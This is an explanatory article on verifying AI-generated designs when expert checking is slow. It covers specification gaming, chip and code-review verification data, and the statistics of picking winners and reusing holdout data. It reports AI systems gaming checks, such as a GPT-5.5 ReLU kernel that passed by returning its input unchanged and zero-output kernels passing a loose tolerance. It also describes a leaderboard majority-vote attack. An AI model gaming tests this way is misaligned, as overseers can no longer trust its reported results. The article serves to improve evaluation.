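# Verifying AI-generated designs in technical fields where human checking is slow

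## What it means to check a design made by an AI

Verifying an AI-generated design means finding out whether it does what its users need. A *design* here is any technical artefact proposed for use, such as a circuit, a program, a recipe for training a model, a molecule or an experimental set-up. Most of the methods engineers already use to check one another's designs also work on designs made by AI. But language models and automated search can produce thousands of candidates, while specialists in some fields still need weeks to judge one.

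A *specification* is a statement of what the design must do, written in words, tests or logic. A *checker* is anything that accepts, rejects or scores the design, such as a test suite, a simulator, a proof tool or a human reviewer. Many checkers compare the design with a *reference design*, a trusted version (often slow and simple) whose behaviour is treated as correct.

A checker can pass a wrong design (a *false accept*) or fail a right one (a *false reject*). False accepts get most of the attention because they end up in products. False rejects often come from defects in the specification. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026), a test of how faithfully coding agents build video games from a written design document, describes two such defects. One is a rule that can never take effect, so a faithful implementation loses marks. The other is a formula that can be read two ways, so the agent and the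 evaluator can reach different answers that are both correct.

### Three ways for a design to be wrong

In a small invented example, the specification asks for a routine that puts any list of numbers in ascending order. The checker runs each routine on ten fixed lists and compares the results with ten stored answers. Three routines pass all ten tests, but none of them sorts every list correctly.

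The first drops repeated numbers, so 3, 1, 3 comes back as 1, 3. None of the ten lists happens to contain a repeat. This is an honest mistake that human programmers often make.

The second routine came from a batch of 5,000. Each routine in the batch compares only some of the numbers, which it picks at random on each run, so it gets any given list right about half the time. Its chance of getting ten out of ten is 1 in 1,024, so the batch should contain about five routines with perfect scores. Anyone who keeps the top scorer will almost certainly keep one of these. It is no better than the routines that failed and scored higher only by luck, which is the usual hazard of picking a winner on noisy data.

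The third does no sorting. It looks up the answers in a stored table of the ten lists. This is *specification gaming*, which means scoring well through a loophole without doing the intended task. A *loophole* is any difference between what the checker rewards and what the specification's author wanted. Here, the loophole exists because the lists never change.

Retesting separates the three. The table gives the number of lists, out of ten, that each routine would get right.

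| Routine | Same ten lists again | Ten fresh lists, no repeats | Ten fresh lists with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops repeated numbers | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Lucky pick from 5,000 | about 5 | about 5 | about 5 |
| Stored answers | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Rerunning the original test exposes only a design that passed by luck. Testing with new lists of the same kind also exposes one that stored the answers. Neither check finds the unintentional bug, which shows up only if someone thinks to try a list with a repeated item.

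The term *specification gaming* comes from research on agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses the outcome its designer intended. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face and earned the reward without any stacking. For language models, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it. *Reward hacking* is an overlapping term. Some researchers use it only for exploits that a model learns during training,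 and others use it for any exploit of a scoring procedure.

Neither definition requires a motive, so a checker can call an output gamed without deciding what the model "wanted". But taken literally, the two-part test also covers the routine that drops repeats, since nobody intended that and it scored ten out of ten. In practice, the routine differs from the lookup table because it really does sort and would look the same if the checker had used ten other lists, while the table makes sense only as an answer to those ten. In real cases the two can be hard to distinguish. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from the flipped block to Move 37, the surprising and pivotal move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and say there is no objective way to tell the two types apart.

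### How four fields check their designs

The *GPU kernel* is the quickest to check of the four kinds of design below. It is a small program, such as a matrix multiplication, that runs in parallel on a graphics processor. An engineer supplies a reference design, commonly written in the machine-learning library PyTorch, and a script automatically checks the kernel against it. The script in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) first compiles the kernel and scores it zero if it does not compile. It then runs the kernel and the reference on the same inputs and requires every output number to agree to within 0.001. (Some tolerance is necessary because computers round differently when they add the same numbers in a different order.) If the kernel passes, the script times it over 100 runs. *AutoKernel* (2026) runs five stages of correctness tests before timing the kernel. The first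 is a single run on a small input and takes under a second. Later stages vary the input size, use numerically difficult values, and run the same input three times to check whether the outputs match bit for bit.

Testing a kernel takes seconds or minutes, but the result covers only the inputs tried. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a kernel that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The standard test inputs were all positive, so the kernel passed by returning any input of the test's shape unchanged, with a recorded speed-up of 374 times. Even a kernel that doesn't exploit the test may behave differently once it is part of a larger system. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) raises this problem for all tests of kernels in isolation, and runs each kernel in a setting close to the complete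 software framework.

A machine-learning model seldom has a full specification, because nobody can write out the rule that separates, say, photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Developers use data instead. They train candidates on one part of it, choose between them on a second part (the *validation set*), and judge the final choice on a third part kept back until then (the *held-out set*). Computing the score takes minutes or hours. Checking whether the training recipe works again from a different random start takes as long as the original training, which can mean weeks for a large model. Outside groups sometimes repeat the evaluation on their own data. The held-out set matters because the model has to work on cases nobody has seen yet. Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* contrasts this with the problems that Google's search system AlphaEvolve works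 on, such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons. A solution to one of those problems doesn't need to work on any other.

Checking a circuit takes weeks to months. Engineers describe a digital circuit's behaviour clock cycle by clock cycle in code at the *register-transfer level* (RTL), usually in the language Verilog. *The Trust Problem*, a set of course notes on chip design by Reddi and Tschand, describes a traditional division of labour in which designers write the circuit, and different people, the verification engineers, write down the properties it must satisfy and run the tools. They simulate the circuit, using a *testbench* to feed it inputs and check its outputs. For small critical modules, engineers can also prove selected properties mathematically. *Equivalence checking* then proves by computer that the RTL and its translation into logic gates give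 the same outputs for every input in scope. A bug found late sends the design back several steps, and one such round can last months.

Chip designs get this much checking because silicon can't be patched. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to give wrong results for certain divisions, and the flaw cost the company $475 million. Having different people design and verify a chip is also a safeguard, since two people are less likely to misread a specification in the same way. Reddi and Tschand worry that this safeguard weakens when similar language models write both the circuit and the properties it is checked against. If the models misread the specification in the same way, the circuit will satisfy the properties and still be wrong.

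A laboratory experiment can take the longest to check. Other scientists can read the protocol in a few hours and look for missing controls or too small a sample, but somebody has to do the experiment to find out whether the effect exists. If the design is a molecule, chemists must make it and measure it, which typically takes weeks or months, and a second laboratory may then repeat the work. Claims about human health take even longer to test. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which someone could propose in one sentence but would need years to test on a general population.

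### Why checking can be easier or harder than designing

Factorisation is the classic case in which checking is easy. An RSA number is the product of two large secret primes, and the company behind the RSA encryption scheme published a list of such numbers in 1991 as a challenge. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI startup Cognition, posted a 130-digit factor of one of them, RSA-260. Hall reports in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that a colleague of Lu's said the search may have taken seven months. Confirming the result takes a single division of RSA-260 by the posted factor.

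Later that month Stephen Weis used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to factor a larger number on the list, and published both factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Claude adapted existing factoring software for graphics processors, and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the equivalent of 30 such processors running for a year. Anyone can check the result by multiplying the two factors and comparing the product with the original number, without having to trust Weis, Claude or the software. The check must also rule out 1 as a factor, because otherwise the number itself times 1 would pass.

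Other tasks take about as much work to check as to do. Adding two 900-digit numbers is one of Wei's examples, and following someone else's data-processing script can take as much work as writing one.

A processor is much harder to check than a factorisation. One calculation settles whether a factorisation is correct, but a processor has to work correctly for every input in every state it can be in. Reddi and Tschand use the example of a simple 32-bit processor. Its 32 registers and one kilobyte of cache alone hold 9,216 bits, and with the remaining parts they estimate roughly 2^10,000 possible states. Testing a billion states a second for the age of the universe would cover about 2^88. The raw count somewhat overstates the task, since many states never occur in operation and many others differ in ways that don't affect the result. Formal proof can cover whole groups of states at once, but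 Reddi and Tschand consider an exhaustive proof for an entire modern processor computationally infeasible.

A tester who could try every state would still need to know the right output for each one, and specifications in ordinary language leave room for disagreement about that. When a circuit written by a language model behaves unexpectedly, the circuit may be wrong, the engineer may have misread the specification, or the specification itself may be wrong.

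Computing theory has an extreme example of the same imbalance. Anyone can write a one-line program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops. A buyer can sensibly send back any program that isn't plainly correct and ask for a simpler one. That works well against obscurity, but less well against a program that looks plainly correct and has one subtle fault. Confirming a reported fault is usually easy, because the buyer can run the program on the input said to trigger it, while showing that no fault exists is harder.

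Designs can therefore be hard to check for different reasons, as the forum post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues in general terms. The processor has too many cases to check, the diet takes too long to test, and the ambiguous game document has no settled right answer to check against. More computing power helps with the processor, but does little for the diet and nothing for the game document.

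Preparation makes some checking easier. Wei points out that reading code for errors is tedious, but someone who has already written a good set of tests can quickly judge any number of programs. The drawback is that the programs are then checked against the tests instead of the specification, as in the sorting example with the ten lists.

### Two questions to ask of any accepted design

How much a passed check tells us about a design depends on whether the checker tests the right thing and how hard the designer has searched for a design that passes.

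The ten sorting lists show why the second matters even when the checker stays the same. If a colleague who has never seen the lists writes one routine and it gets ten out of ten, that is decent evidence that it sorts, at least for lists without repeated items. The same score from the best of 5,000 random routines is hardly evidence, because at least one of them was almost certain to get it. And if the designer could read the lists, or keep revising the routine to raise its score, the routine may fit those ten lists without sorting others correctly.

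Search also gets stronger as AI systems improve. Krakovna and colleagues observed that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution, while a poorer one misses it and stays closer to what the designer meant. A specification that was good enough for one system may therefore be inadequate for a more capable one. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. Wei lists speed and the ability to check many solutions at once among the properties that help. These properties also let an AI make many attempts to pass the checker, so a quick checker needs to be accurate too.

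A bad enough checker will pass wrong designs even when nobody is searching for designs that exploit it. KernelBench, a public set of 250 kernel-writing problems, accepts low-precision outputs within 0.01 of the reference. One problem applies softmax, a function that turns a row of numbers into fractions that add up to one, to rows of 393,216 entries. Each correct output is about 0.0000025, roughly 4,000 times smaller than the tolerance, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports that such exploits appeared in ordinary sampling from a language model, before anyone had trained the model to improve its score.

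## Surveys and field records: how slow human checking is and how much it misses

Chip design has an unusually long record of the results of specialist checking. Siemens EDA, which sells software for designing and verifying chips, and the research firm Wilson Research Group have surveyed engineers since 2007. The main outcome in these surveys is *first-silicon success*, meaning the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough to go into production. Otherwise, the team corrects the design and pays for another round of manufacturing, called a *respin*.

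*Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, from Siemens' Verification Academy, a training site for verification engineers, reports that 30% to 33% of projects managed this in each survey from 2010 to 2020, except in 2018, when 26% did. The figure has fallen in every survey since 2020.

| Survey | First-silicon success |
|---|---|
| 2010 to 2020 | 30–33% (26% in 2018) |
| 2022 | 24% |
| 2024 | 14.4% |
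| 2026 | 5% |

Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* had 604 participants. The 5% refers to the 320 who worked on chips with fixed circuitry. The other 284 worked on *field-programmable gate arrays* (FPGAs), chips whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Verification Academy reports that checking whether the design behaves correctly took an average of 49% of project time in the fixed-circuitry group and 51% in the FPGA group. Even so, 98% of the FPGA participants said that at least one non-trivial bug had escaped into production, up from 87% in Verification Academy's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* for 2024.

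Errors in the chip's logic remain a major cause of respins, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a blog post by Harry Foster, the company's chief scientist for verification. Participants also blamed firmware (the low-level software that runs on the chip), safety, security, power, clocking and timing. Some of the logic errors start in the specification. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, a Siemens competitor, said of the 2024 survey that 70% of respins came from design errors due to changes in the specification, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*.

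The surveys show that something important usually gets past the checks, even when checking takes half the project, but they don't show what fraction of all faults the checks miss. A team that catches 999 bugs out of 1,000 and a team that catches one out of two may both need a respin for the bug they missed.

### How far to trust the chip surveys

The long decline from 30% to 5% spans a change in how the survey team found participants. Until 2022 the team recruited from industry lists, including Verification Academy's own members. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* reports that in 2024 a commercial sample provider began to supply participants and screen them for relevant experience, and it warns against treating the two periods as exactly comparable. Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* for 2024 conflicts with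 that date, as it still describes a random sample from industry lists. The fall to 24% came before the switch, so the new recruitment can't account for all of the decline.

The drop from 14.4% to 5% is better supported, although the 5% represents only 16 of 320 participants. If the 320 were a random sample, the margin of error would run from about 3% to 8%, which is too narrow to explain the drop. Skipped questions probably don't explain it either. Non-response in 2026 was 0% to 5% on most questions and about 10% at most. If 10% had skipped the question about first silicon and all of them had succeeded, the true share would be about 14.5%, no lower than in 2024, but nothing suggests that successful teams avoided the question. Non-response was higher on some questions in 2024, so the 2024 figure may be the less reliable of the two.

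A change in who took part is harder to dismiss. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* notes a rise in participants working on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. As an invented example, suppose 3% of these chips succeed and 25% of all others do. If the hard chips went from 50% of the sample to 90%, overall success would fall from 14% to about 5% without any kind of chip doing worse.

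Siemens also has a commercial interest in the results, since bad news about verification helps it sell verification tools. It wrote the questions and analysed the answers, though Wilson Research Group ran the 2024 survey and Siemens kept its account team's customer list out of the sample. Recurring questions have kept the same wording since 2007, so a slant in the wording could make every figure look worse than it should, but wouldn't by itself produce a decline.

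Schirrmeister said that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. Matt Graham of Cadence, another competitor, described firms that had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without the staff to match. If that is common, part of the decline may come from less checking per chip rather than harder chips. Foster writes that the study does not establish that any single factor lowers first-silicon success.

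The surveys provide only a baseline for assessing AI-generated designs, because they don't compare circuits written by AI with circuits written by people. Their new questions on AI are about its use in checking. In Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants report using AI or machine learning in verification beyond pilot projects, and 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated. The definition is broad enough to include machine-learning methods much older than language models.

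### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies log every proposed change and review, so researchers can observe checking directly instead of asking engineers about it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such logs from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. Output meant the number of *pull requests* merged per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before it is merged into the main version.

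The logs cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. He and colleagues compared developers' output with their own earlier output and with that of other developers in the same month, and estimated that AI had raised output by a factor of 1.46. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once, so the comparison can't show whether AI caused it.

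The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Review changed as follows.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

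The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month both before and after the change, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say, so a silent approval doesn't prove carelessness. But if reviewers were reading the additional changes just as closely, they should have found more to comment on, unless the changes had become cleaner.

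AI-authored changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues attribute the delay to a shortage of reviewers' time rather than to worse code. Developers may also have used AI on more complicated changes, which size alone wouldn't reveal.

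### What a reverted change reveals

Counting *reverts*, changes that undo an earlier change, is a common way to look for bad code that got through review. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the period, even though there was much less human review, and it didn't rise when individual developers adopted AI. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

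That conclusion is reasonable but narrow. A faulty change gets reverted only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change, and decides to undo the change rather than fix it with another one, so unnoticed faults leave no revert. Some reverts don't involve faulty code, because a team may change its mind about a feature.

The revert rate can stay flat while quality falls. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes are faulty, and the team notices 40% of the faults and reverts half of those. That makes 10 reverts, or 1%. If the number of faulty changes doubles to 100, but the team knows its code less well and notices only 20% of the faults, it still makes 10 reverts if it reverts half of those it notices. Nothing in the company's records shows that this happened, but the revert rate alone can't rule it out.

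Fast growth also lowers the revert rate a little, because this month's reverts undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer changes. AI-authored pull requests were less likely to be reverts, but that comparison only covers whether a person or an AI wrote the revert, not which of them wrote the code it undid.

The data on bug fixes are less reassuring. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Developers may have been using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been repairing new AI-written code. The company's records don't distinguish the two. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-authored change, the developer who made it was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there, which is some evidence against the second explanation.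 But the test doesn't show whether a fix touched the same files, and it misses bugs that take longer than two weeks to surface or that somebody else fixes.

So the records make a sudden rise in obvious breakages unlikely, but they don't show how many less obvious faults got through. To count those, someone has to re-examine accepted changes, as project maintainers did with test-passing patches in audits described later. He and colleagues also recorded how many pull requests received an automated review, but not how many faults the AI reviewers caught, which would take controlled trials to measure. The company was also a favourable case, with no cap on spending for AI tools and many new code repositories, so other firms may not see the same gains.

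### More code than releases

Merged code is not yet a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and matched their activity with records of their AI use. They measured activity in *commits*, the saved changes that make up a project's history. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive coding agents brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

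The gains shrank further down the production chain. The number of commits rose 180%, projects 50%, and releases 30%. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps on four major app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

Their explanation is that AI speeds up some steps of production while people remain the bottleneck in others. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard textbook formula with that elasticity shows how tight the limit can be. If AI effort *A* and human effort *H* count equally and both start at 1, output is

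(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling *A* while *H* stays at 1 raises output by about 21%. Even unlimited AI effort raises it by only about 26%. The equal weights are an arbitrary choice for this illustration, and different weights would change the 26% limit.

The gap between 180% and 30% can't all be attributed to waiting for checks, because people also decide what to build, talk to customers and choose when to release. Commits are also a loose measure of work, since a tool that saves its progress more often produces more of them. The result is consistent with human checking limiting output, but it doesn't separate checking from the other things people do. The review logs from He and colleagues are better evidence on whether checking limits output, though they come from only one company.

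### The same complaint from laboratory science

In science, checking often means running an experiment, and the evidence on how slow this is comes mostly from researchers' own accounts. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's own researchers and engineers, argues that AI agents have made hypotheses and candidate solutions easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive. Automated laboratories may help in some fields, but they are expensive and at an early stage, and cells still need time to grow.

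José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had spent most of a decade working out how some drug-resistant bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to move between host species. In 2024, before the team had published the result, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, DeepMind's research agent. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, with the team's own ranked first. DeepMind says the tool could have saved Penadés years of work. But he could recognise the right answer at once because his laboratory had already done the experiments. A team without those results would still have needed to test the five explanations.

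Gary Peltz at Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates and the AI agent Co-Scientist chose three, and all five needed the same laboratory tests on live human liver cells. Two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked the scarring, while neither of Peltz's helped. Five drugs are too few to show that the agent chooses better than an expert, and a benefit in liver cells doesn't establish that a drug will work in patients.

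Specialists also have to spend time finding mistakes in the reasoning. Vivek Natarajan, who co-leads the Co-Scientist project, says that a single invented claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output. Catching such an error can require a scientist with deep expertise, according to Google DeepMind's essay. Mathematics has an advantage because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. But Thang Luong, who led DeepMind's work on a proof-writing agent called Aletheia, still expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces results faster than people can review them.

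DeepMind makes the agents in question and is investing in automated laboratories, so it has reasons to describe ideas as plentiful and to ask governments to pay for more testing, as the essay does. Ryan Cory-Wright of Imperial College London, who is outside the company, makes much the same argument in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, also without data. Neither account measures how many AI-generated hypotheses are waiting to be tested, how long they wait, or how many turn out to be wrong.

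## What statistics says about picking the best of many designs

When people can't check every candidate, they usually use a quick automatic score to pick one and check only that one. The batch of 5,000 random sorting routines was an extreme example of what can go wrong. Statistics can also estimate the harm in more ordinary searches, where the candidates are decent and the score is only slightly noisy.

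### How much of a winning score is luck

Suppose a team trains *n* equally good classifiers and scores each on a sample of test examples. Each score is the true accuracy plus a random error, which depends on how many easy examples the sample contains. Assume for now that the errors are independent and normally distributed.

The best of *n* scores stays below a value *x* only if all *n* scores do. If each score has probability *F*(*x*) of staying below *x*, the best has probability *F*(*x*)ⁿ. For example, if one classifier has a 10% chance of beating a given score, the best of ten has about a 65% chance, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.65. Averaging over this distribution gives the expected best score. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a close approximation for up to 100 million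 candidates: the expected best score is (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the true value.

For a classifier that is 90% accurate and tested on 5,000 examples, the standard deviation of its measured accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 5,000), or about 0.42 percentage points.

| Equal candidates | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the truth | Expected best score if all are 90% accurate |
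|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 90.7% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 91.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 91.4% |

A developer who tried 1,000 variants and reported the best score would be claiming a 1.4-point gain that was only luck. This false gain grows slowly with the number of candidates, but a smaller test makes it much larger. On a test of 500 examples, the best of 1,000 would score about 94%.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect. It requires only that each score be right on average, not that candidates be equal, errors independent or the distribution normal. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. If W is the top scorer and B is the truly best candidate, then W scored at least as high as B, and W's true value is no higher than B's. W's excess, meaning its score minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as B's. B is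 identified by its true value rather than its score, so its excess averages zero, and W's must average zero or more.

The curse weakens when the candidates' true values differ, because the highest score then more often belongs to the best candidate. With three equal candidates, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the figure is 0.54, and at two standard deviations it is 0.21. The last two numbers come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of an error in their simulation. The original article understated them as 0.22 and 0.05.

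### What to do with the winner's score

The top scorer is still the best choice if the candidates looked equally promising beforehand and their scores are equally noisy, but its score tends to overstate how good it is. Testing the winner once more on fresh examples gives an estimate without this bias.

If no fresh examples are available, the team can lower the winner's score towards the average. According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), if real differences account for half the variance in the scores, half of the winner's lead over the average is real. Suppose the true accuracies of 100 classifiers also vary with a standard deviation of 0.42 points. The winner should then score about 1.5 points above the average candidate, with about 0.75 points of that lead due to luck. Ben-Haim objects that this kind of remedy requires knowing how much the true values vary.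 A team with many candidates can estimate this variation by scoring some of them twice on separate samples.

Lowering inflated scores doesn't settle which of two closely matched designs is better. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of language-model leaderboards, simulated two models with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The correction reduced the inflation, but the models were still hard to rank.

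A search that tries one change at a time and keeps it only if the score rises has the same problem. Suppose a change lowers true accuracy by 0.42 points, and the measured difference has a standard deviation of 0.42 points. The change will appear to help about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured gain will average about 0.2 points.

### Candidates that take the same test

The table of best scores was calculated for independent errors, but candidates are usually scored on the same test. If the sample contains unusually many blurred photographs, all the classifiers' scores fall together, and this shared error doesn't give any of them an advantage. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), as in a formula from *Decision System Engineering* (2026). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, so the best of 1,000 classifiers would score about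 0.7 points too high instead of 1.4. The shared error can still make the whole batch look better or worse than it is.

Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured how much a shared test helps. One comparison used eight configurations of a small language model and 64 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, either giving all eight configurations the same 64 questions or giving each its own eight. The winning score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by an average of 3.1 points with shared questions and 18.9 points with separate ones. Across all their comparisons, the median ratio of the excess with separate questions to the excess with shared ones was 4.9.

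Part of that advantage comes from each configuration answering eight times as many questions, which takes more computing but no extra test material. Positive correlation isn't guaranteed either, since it failed to hold throughout one of the nine groups of candidates that Viakhirev and colleagues examined.

### When each score guides the next attempt

The discussion so far assumes that the candidates were fixed before scoring. An AI agent usually reads a score, revises its design and submits again, so later candidates depend on the test data. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, separate this dependence from two other sources of false improvement: picking the best candidate within a round and testing over many rounds. Those two would remain even if every round used fresh data.

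*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows the danger of adaptive reuse with an attack on a machine-learning competition's leaderboard. Competitors have to predict hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then submits their majority vote. The kept guesses match slightly more than half of the hidden labels on average, and the vote combines these small advantages into a higher score.

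With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random guesses, the best single guess should score about 52.6%, while the majority vote should reach about 61%. On new labels, both would be right half the time. The vote's false advantage grows like √(*k*/*n*) for *k* guesses and *n* labels. For candidates fixed in advance, the false advantage grows only like √(ln *k*/*n*).

Few developers would do this on purpose, but an agent does something similar when it tries hundreds of small changes, keeps each one that seems to help, and combines them.

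### Counting the possible messages

A guarantee is still possible if little information about the validation data reaches the designer. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) makes this argument for data analysis in general. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies it to AI agents that develop machine-learning models.

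Suppose a colleague holds a validation set of *n* examples and may send the designer one message from a list of *M* that the two agreed on before collecting the data. The designer then builds a model using the message and the training data.

1. For each message, consider the model that the designer would build on receiving it. (Treat random choices, such as the model's starting weights, as already made.) That gives at most *M* models, none of which depends on the validation data.
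2. For any one of these models, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of numbers between 0 and 1, limits the chance of a misleading score. The validation score differs from the true one by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²).
3. The chance that this happens to at least one of the *M* models is at most *M* times as large, or 2*M*e^(−2*n*ε²).
4. Setting that equal to a tolerable failure probability δ and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(2*M*/δ)/(2*n*)).
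5. Whichever message arrives, the designer's actual model is one of the *M*. So with probability at least 1 − δ, its validation score is within ε of the truth.

The margin does not depend on how clever the designer is or how many models the designer trains along the way. With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a 32-bit message gives a margin of 5.1 percentage points. A 5,000-bit message gives a useless margin of 59 points, as it should, because that message could contain the correct answer to every yes-or-no example.

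When the designer submits many attempts, the message is the whole series of replies. *VERSE* (2026), a method for improving the software around an AI agent, counts how much each kind of reply can add to that message. The table applies those counts to 50 attempts on 5,000 examples, each of which a model gets right or wrong.

| Reply after each attempt | Possible series of replies | Margin at 95% confidence |
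|---|---|---|
| Whether the score improved | 2^50 | 6.2 points |
| The exact score | 5,001^50 | 21 points |
| Which examples improved or got worse | 3^250,000 | no useful guarantee |

These margins cover the worst case. A designer who sees exact scores usually won't be off by 21 points, but the argument doesn't rule out an error that large.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits how much a leaderboard reveals. It stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set step, say one percentage point, the Ladder publishes the new score rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the last published score. With a one-point step, the published score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions arrive, which keeps the number of possible sequences of published scores small.

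The worst-case error then grows roughly like (ln *k*/*n*)^(1/3) for *k* submissions and a sample of size *n*, so even a very large number of submissions adds limited error. Hardt (2017) added randomness to the method in *Climbing a shaky ladder* and improved the dependence on sample size from *n*^(−1/3) to *n*^(−0.4).

The majority-vote attack fails against the Ladder because every new record makes the next one harder to set. On average, only seven or eight guesses in a series of 1,000 random ones set a record, so the attacker has little to combine. Opening more accounts helps the attacker, though. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A team of AI agents could gain the same advantage if each has its own Ladder on the same data and they pool what they learn.

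Bertran and colleagues limited each reply to one bit, which shows whether the new model beats the best so far. They set maximums of 50 queries and seven improvements in advance, and their worked example uses a validation set of 5,000 examples. The first query always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. The seventh improvement therefore depends on which of the other 49 queries produced the remaining six, with about 14 million possibilities. To cover all seven scores with 95% confidence, they allow each one a failure probability of 0.05/7.

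| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

A guarantee this wide is enough to confirm a large improvement but not a gain of one point. Shrinking the last margin to one point would take about 110,000 examples. Bertran and colleagues also derive tighter margins for accurate classifiers. For one that scored 94% on 5,000 images, the range runs from 2.5 points below the score to 2.0 above it. The single bit seems to hinder the agents little, judging by experiments in the next section.

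The guarantee fails if the agent has any other source of information about the validation data. The agent might be able to open the file, or the language model behind it might have seen the data during its original training. Choosing the limits after seeing the results also invalidates the margins.

An accurate score doesn't by itself prove that each new version beats the last. Sun and colleagues designed their method, REUSE, to test for that improvement. Like the one-bit Ladder, it hides the scores and reveals to the agent only whether a candidate was accepted, and which one. It also requires stronger evidence as the number of possible acceptance histories grows. Suppose a candidate and the current system disagree on 100 tasks. In a single comparison, the candidate would pass an ordinary 5% significance test by winning 60 of them. Under REUSE, in round 20 of a search with eight candidates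 per round and three earlier acceptances, it would have to win about 85.

### The reusable holdout

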